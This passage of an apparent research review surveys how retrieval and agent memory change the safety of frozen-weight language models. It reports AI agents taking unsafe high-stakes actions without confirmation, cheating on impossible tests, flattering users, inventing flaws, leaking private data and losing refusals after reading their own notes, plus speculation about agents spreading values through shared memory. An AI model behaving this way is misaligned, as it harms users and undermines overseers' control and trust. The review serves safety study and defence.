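The other qualification is that FST's "same score" was measured with its prompt. On CodeIO, the FST model scored 43.1% with the prompt it was trained with and 25.1% without it, while a model trained by RL alone scored 38.1% without a special prompt. The FST weights had moved less partly because they had learned less. Much of the skill disappears if the developer loses the prompt or another company uses the weights without it. The weights and prompt are also closely matched to each other. On HoVer-hard, giving the FST weights a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%.

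One way to avoid this dependence is to transfer what the prompt teaches into the weights. The researchers trained the model, without the prompt, to match the answers of a fixed copy that had the prompt. They used reverse KL, so the copy was in effect a reference that had more information than the model being trained. On the HoVer task, the trained model did better than the prompt alone, but it levelled off well below FST.

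### A model that stopped learning

To test plasticity, Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with RL and another with FST, then trained both on HoVer-hard with ordinary RL for 400 updates. The model first trained with RL fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there. The FST model learned nearly as well as a model with no mathematics training. The difference was much smaller when the first subject was physics, with final scores of 19.9% after RL and 24.2% after FST.

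This weakens the case for treating stability and plasticity as opposites, because the model that was free to change during the first task could barely learn the second. Unrestricted training can apparently use up a model's capacity to change. A developer who judges an anchor only by how much it slows learning on the current task may therefore miss its benefit to later learning.

The researchers think FST preserved plasticity because it kept the weights close to the base model. That fits the physics result but not the mathematics one. In mathematics, the difference in plasticity was greatest, yet FST had not reduced the KL distance from the base model, so something else must have caused the difference.

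The complete collapse may also have a simpler cause than lost plasticity. The original model succeeds on HoVer-hard only 2.6% of the time. If training on mathematics made it write queries in a form that never succeeds, RL would have no successes to learn from, even if the network could still learn. SFT on a few correct queries would distinguish the two explanations. If the model then began to learn, it had kept its plasticity and had only stopped producing the successes that RL needs.

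A longer experiment compared FST with the usual remedies. The researchers trained one model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, for 200 updates each. One version of RL mixed in examples from earlier tasks (replay), and another had a KL penalty towards the base model (β = 0.001). The table shows accuracy on CodeIO, the task where the methods differed most.

| Method | Accuracy on CodeIO |
|---|---|
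| RL | 20.4% |
| RL with replay | 19.1% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 20.2% |
| RL with one optimised prompt per task | 34.2% |
| FST | 40.6% |

All five methods kept between 44% and 46% accuracy on HoVer, so forgetting was not the problem. Plain RL stalled on the second task, and adding replay or a KL penalty did not fix this. The penalty did not cause the stall, since RL also stalled without it. The researchers tried only one penalty strength (β) and don't report how much it constrained the model, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more plasticity or blocked more learning.

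A single prompt per task recovered about two-thirds of the difference between RL and FST. Some of that is the prompt's immediate effect, because an optimised prompt had already raised the untrained model to 30.2% on the same task, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the weights had become better at learning. The order of the tasks also mattered. With physics first and HoVer last, FST was still well ahead on CodeIO, but RL did better on HoVer, by 49.0% to 45.6%. Both methods learned all the tasks in a series of six easier ones, and FST ended 4.5 points ahead on average.

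There is also evidence that the old trade-off between stability and plasticity exists inside the network. Kim and colleagues measured how well a model's internal features separated the categories of old and new tasks. Stability and plasticity had an average correlation of −0.74, and the correlation was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and score. When measured from the models' answers instead, the average correlation was −0.13, and it was positive for some models. These were classification tasks, mostly on small models, so the comparison with FST is loose. But a trade-off in the features does not necessarily appear in what a model can do, particularly when a prompt can help it use the features it has.

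## Whether a model with frozen weights stays aligned and can be corrected

An aligned reference that passed its tests can later behave differently even if its weights are frozen, because its behaviour also depends on the context. The tests measured how the model responds to a question x, perhaps with a short set of instructions. Users get responses drawn from R(y|c, x), where the context c may include retrieved documents and months of notes. If an announcement in the prompt can raise the probability that the model gives the new chief executive's name from one in a million to 99%, other text can change other answers just as much.

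Like freezing the weights, anchoring doesn't stop retrieved text or memory from changing a model's behavior. An anchor compares two models on the same prompt, so a KL of zero means only that the new model responds to a given context as the reference would. A developer who updates the weights and also uses retrieval or memory therefore takes on the risks of both.

### Documents that weaken refusals

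*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For retrieval, each model received five Wikipedia paragraphs per question and instructions to answer only from them. Eight of the models were much less safe with retrieval. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them.

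Dangerous documents account for little of the rise in unsafe answers with retrieval. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the documents were safe. For GPT-4o, safe documents raised the rate from 3.6% to 11.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The researchers read some of these answers and found that models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways, and sometimes added dangerous knowledge of their own despite the instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training for the refusals to carry over, but they didn't test this. The experiment changed the instructions along with the documents, so it can't separate their effects.

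Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more closely in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They wrote 346 dangerous questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and asked five small open models each question under four conditions. The table shows how often the models answered correctly, so lower is better.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Documents on the topic only | Unrelated documents |
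|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A document containing the answer made every model far more likely to give it, while documents merely on the topic had less effect. When automated judges rated the responses for harm, only Qwen was clearly worse with on-topic documents than with none, and Phi was slightly worse, which qualifies the earlier result. Some of the difference may come from how An and colleagues classified documents. They called a document unsafe only if two judges agreed, and a few "safe" ones may have contained part of an answer.

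Unrelated documents produced the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt alone does not cause the harm. But many of those refusals are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. When asked for a way to cause fatal car accidents, Phi refused without documents because the request was dangerous, but when given articles about gardening, it refused because they didn't mention the subject. That second kind of refusal may disappear once the search finds a relevant page.

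Tests without documents can also mislead a developer who is choosing between models. Without documents, Qwen was the third safest of the five models, but it was the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

### Notes that change later behaviour

Memory raises the same problem over a longer period. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder work on software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. With those strategies in the prompt and the weights unchanged, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused did not lead to a successful attack.

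In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 histories of past actions and customer ratings, then gave them to seven models with a new request. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the histories. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a medical assistant whose past reassurance had earned good ratings, suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound.

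The change can be abrupt. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten requests at a time, so the exact shape of the drop is uncertain. Still, a developer who tests every few weeks could easily miss a change this sudden.

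Invented histories might exaggerate the danger. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models write their own notes during ordinary tasks, then loaded the notes into new sessions. In one experiment, a user asked the agent to stop checking with them during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The later tasks had much higher stakes, such as a large payment run, and each contained a problem the agent would have found by checking. The table gives one result from each line of experiments, chosen from the models with large effects.

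| Earlier sessions | Later behaviour | Model | No memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User waives confirmation for minor chores | Takes an unsafe high-stakes action in coding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 81% |
| User asks for kindness after a painful event | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User complains of feedback that missed errors | Claims flaws in sound arguments | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
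| Agent correctly updates outdated software tests | Cheats on tasks with impossible tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

In the first row, a short note in the context raised unsafe actions from 1% to 81% without changing any weights. If a weight update had the same effect, the new model would be at least 3.2 nats from its reference on those tasks, and a KL penalty would resist the change. The second row shows the kind of flattery that OpenAI's update introduced through training, but here it came from a user asking for kindness.

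The notes also affected behavior in other settings. Permission given during coding chores led to unsafe actions about as often in everyday tasks as in coding. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects, but these agents extended a permission too far rather than becoming generally hostile.

The problem comes partly from how the notes are written, since raters judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. But when Liang and colleagues replaced the notes with the full transcript, which keeps the original scope, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, cheated about as often with notes (19%) as without them (18%), but it claimed flaws in 54% of sound arguments after the complaints about feedback.

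These scenarios were built to reveal harm, the notes loaded automatically whether or not they were relevant, and most of the models came from one company. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens to real users.

### How the risk grows with memory

Counting an agent's failures over time isn't enough to show that memory causes them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on Enron messages from the period before the company collapsed. Violations rose both with and without memory because the messages became more sensitive.

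They therefore saved the agent's memory at intervals and gave the same 40 requests to the agent with each saved copy and to an agent with no memory. They counted a violation only when the agent without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. In a simulated medical practice, for example, an assistant might include one patient's details in a reply to another. Violation rates generally rose as memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old material. For a design that keeps only recent messages, they often stayed between 10% and 20%. The 40 requests had all caused trouble in a pilot run, but randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

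The researchers also tested agents that work inside a user's computer. Each agent had a saved note describing a workflow that would expose passwords or keys. Adding as many as 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer notes made agents more likely to follow that workflow in all seven combinations of model and software.

Studies disagree about which kind of memory is safest. Liang and colleagues usually found more harm from short notes than from transcripts, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more harm from designs that summarise. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which measured compliance with harmful requests, found the largest losses in safety with detailed memories and the smallest with abstract ones. These findings may all be right, since a summary can drop the limits on a permission or merge two people's records, while a detailed personal history may make a harmful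 request seem legitimate.

Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as reference material and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. In the experiment with invented histories, unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with misleading memories, reports that a safety prompt cut failures on question answering from 76.2% to 55.5% but did not help in multi-step workflows.

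### What frozen weights still offer

Freezing a model's weights makes changes in its behaviour easier to find and undo, but doesn't prevent them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, calls updates bounded if they limit how far an agent can drift from the version its developer tested, and legible rather than opaque if people can read them, as they can notes in plain language. The post treats both as matters of degree and argues that the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and opaque.

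If an agent stores what it learns as text, a developer can read and filter what the agent kept, and delete memories when its behaviour drifts too far. There is good evidence that deletion works, because every experiment above with a no-memory condition in effect tests it. Without the memories, unsafe behaviour returned to its original rate, which was often close to zero.

Repairing weights is less dependable than deleting a bad note. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A developer can restore an old checkpoint, but that discards everything the model has learned since, whereas deleting one note keeps the others. Neither restoring a checkpoint nor deleting a note recovers a payment that an agent has already sent.

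Text can greatly change how a model with frozen weights behaves. One note could turn an agent that almost always checked into one that usually didn't. The change ends when a new session starts without memory, because the model is again exactly the one that passed the tests.

Reading the notes is useful but doesn't reliably reveal which are dangerous. A person can see that "Just proceed" is too broad a lesson to take from one clean-up. But Liang and colleagues found that ratings of a note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it caused, and they conclude that auditing the text alone is not enough.

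Checking the retrieved text against the request works better. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this check before the model answers, for instance by looking for details that belong to a different person. It caught 97% of the memory-caused violations in the medical scenario and 98% in the university registrar scenario. Its combined scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false in the medical scenario, and somewhat more in the registrar scenario. That may be tolerable if the system can respond to a warning by answering without the suspect memory.

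As a caveat, the post notes that agents that share a memory can pass values to one another. It cites Alex Mallen's argument that long-term, influence-seeking values are especially likely to spread this way, because an agent that holds them has a motive to write them where later agents will read them. This is a prediction. In the cases documented so far, the spread happened through people, who copied prompts that revive a particular chatbot persona and posted them online.

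Text is also easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could copy them to start new agents with the same character, without anyone stealing the weights. The post still describes opaque shared memory as the greater worry.

Testing before release also becomes harder. A developer can write a large artificial memory, but can't easily imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use. Periodically testing copies of deployed agents would help, but it would be expensive.

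### Overriding facts through context

Freezing the weights is equivalent to using an infinitely strong anchor. In the formula p = σ(logit q + 1/β), the term 1/β goes to zero as the anchor strength β grows, so p approaches q. A flaw therefore stays in the weights no matter how many raters object to it, and the only way to correct it is to override it through the context each time.

Supplying facts in the prompt works well when the model never learned them. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about events after their training data ended. The models answered 1.3% to 10% of the questions correctly on their own, and 72% to 87% when given a passage containing the right answer. But five of the six accepted false passages at least as readily as true ones. When given a false passage, the six models repeated its wrong answer 72% to 94% of the time.

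Correcting a trained error is a different task because the model already has an answer. Lai and Huang tested conflicts between a model's own answer and a supplied passage, using 1,827 questions about earlier events. The models could answer many of these questions without the passage. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to use both its own knowledge and the passage and, if the two disagreed, to give the answer it believed. In another, they told it to check whether the passage was reliable and then answer from the passage or abstain.

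| Model | False passage accepted, "answer you believe" | False passage accepted, "check the passage" | Correct with a true passage, "answer you believe" | Correct with a true passage, "check the passage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
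| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Asking for a check made every model worse on both measures, probably because this prompt also made the passage the only permitted source. The models often replaced a correct answer with the planted one when the passage was false, and abstained when it was true.

These results suggest that a document can usually override what a model remembers if the instructions give the document priority. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites research from 2021 in which models often kept a memorised fact when the context contradicted it, so newer models may be easier to correct. They are also easier to mislead. Warning models about misleading passages and telling them to prioritise their own knowledge restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. The same instructions might well lead a model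 to reject accurate corrections of its mistakes.

When a model's weights encode one chief executive's name and a document gives another, the conflict alone doesn't show whether the weights are out of date or the document is false. The developer has to prevent false documents from causing such conflicts by controlling what goes into the document store. *FutureBench* doesn't test outdated beliefs directly, because it pairs false passages with correct answers, so how often true documents correct a model's confident errors remains unmeasured.

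### Overriding refusals and habits

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that rewriting the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, can substantially raise or lower how often a model refuses. However, the models were still biased towards words that begin a refusal when they also gave some probability to a helpful reply. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes another approach that needs no retraining, in which the model writes out its safety reasoning before deciding whether to comply.

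A developer could therefore tell a frozen model that it is serving pharmacists and should answer questions about doses. But the instruction might also weaken refusals that should stay, since the retrieval experiments show how easily added context can do this by accident. The developer would need to test the model, with the instruction in place, on both the pharmacist's question and dangerous questions that look similar.

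The most direct evidence on how well instructions override training comes from habits of style and format. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with instructions to do things fine-tuning discourages, such as making deliberate mistakes, writing code without comments, or giving advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7% in English. Several models without extended reasoning scored between 30% and 50%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on giving deliberately wrong answers.

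Reasoning before answering seems to help. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length scored 54.2%, against 40.3% for the one that doesn't. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The instructions are also deliberately odd, and a model that resists giving wrong answers may be behaving as its developer intended. Still, instructions that fail a quarter of the time are a poor substitute for removing a serious flaw.

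None of these experiments covers a flaw that nobody has noticed, such as a bias in scoring job applications. Context can't override a flaw unless someone has written an instruction for it. Even then, the instruction has to be present in every session, and anyone who runs the weights without it gets the original behaviour back.

The instruction also shares the prompt with everything else the agent has stored. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions affect an agent less as its memory grows, which would explain why unrelated notes made agents less careful with passwords. A correction that works in an empty session may therefore fail after months of use, so a developer should test it with a memory as full as the deployed agent's will be.
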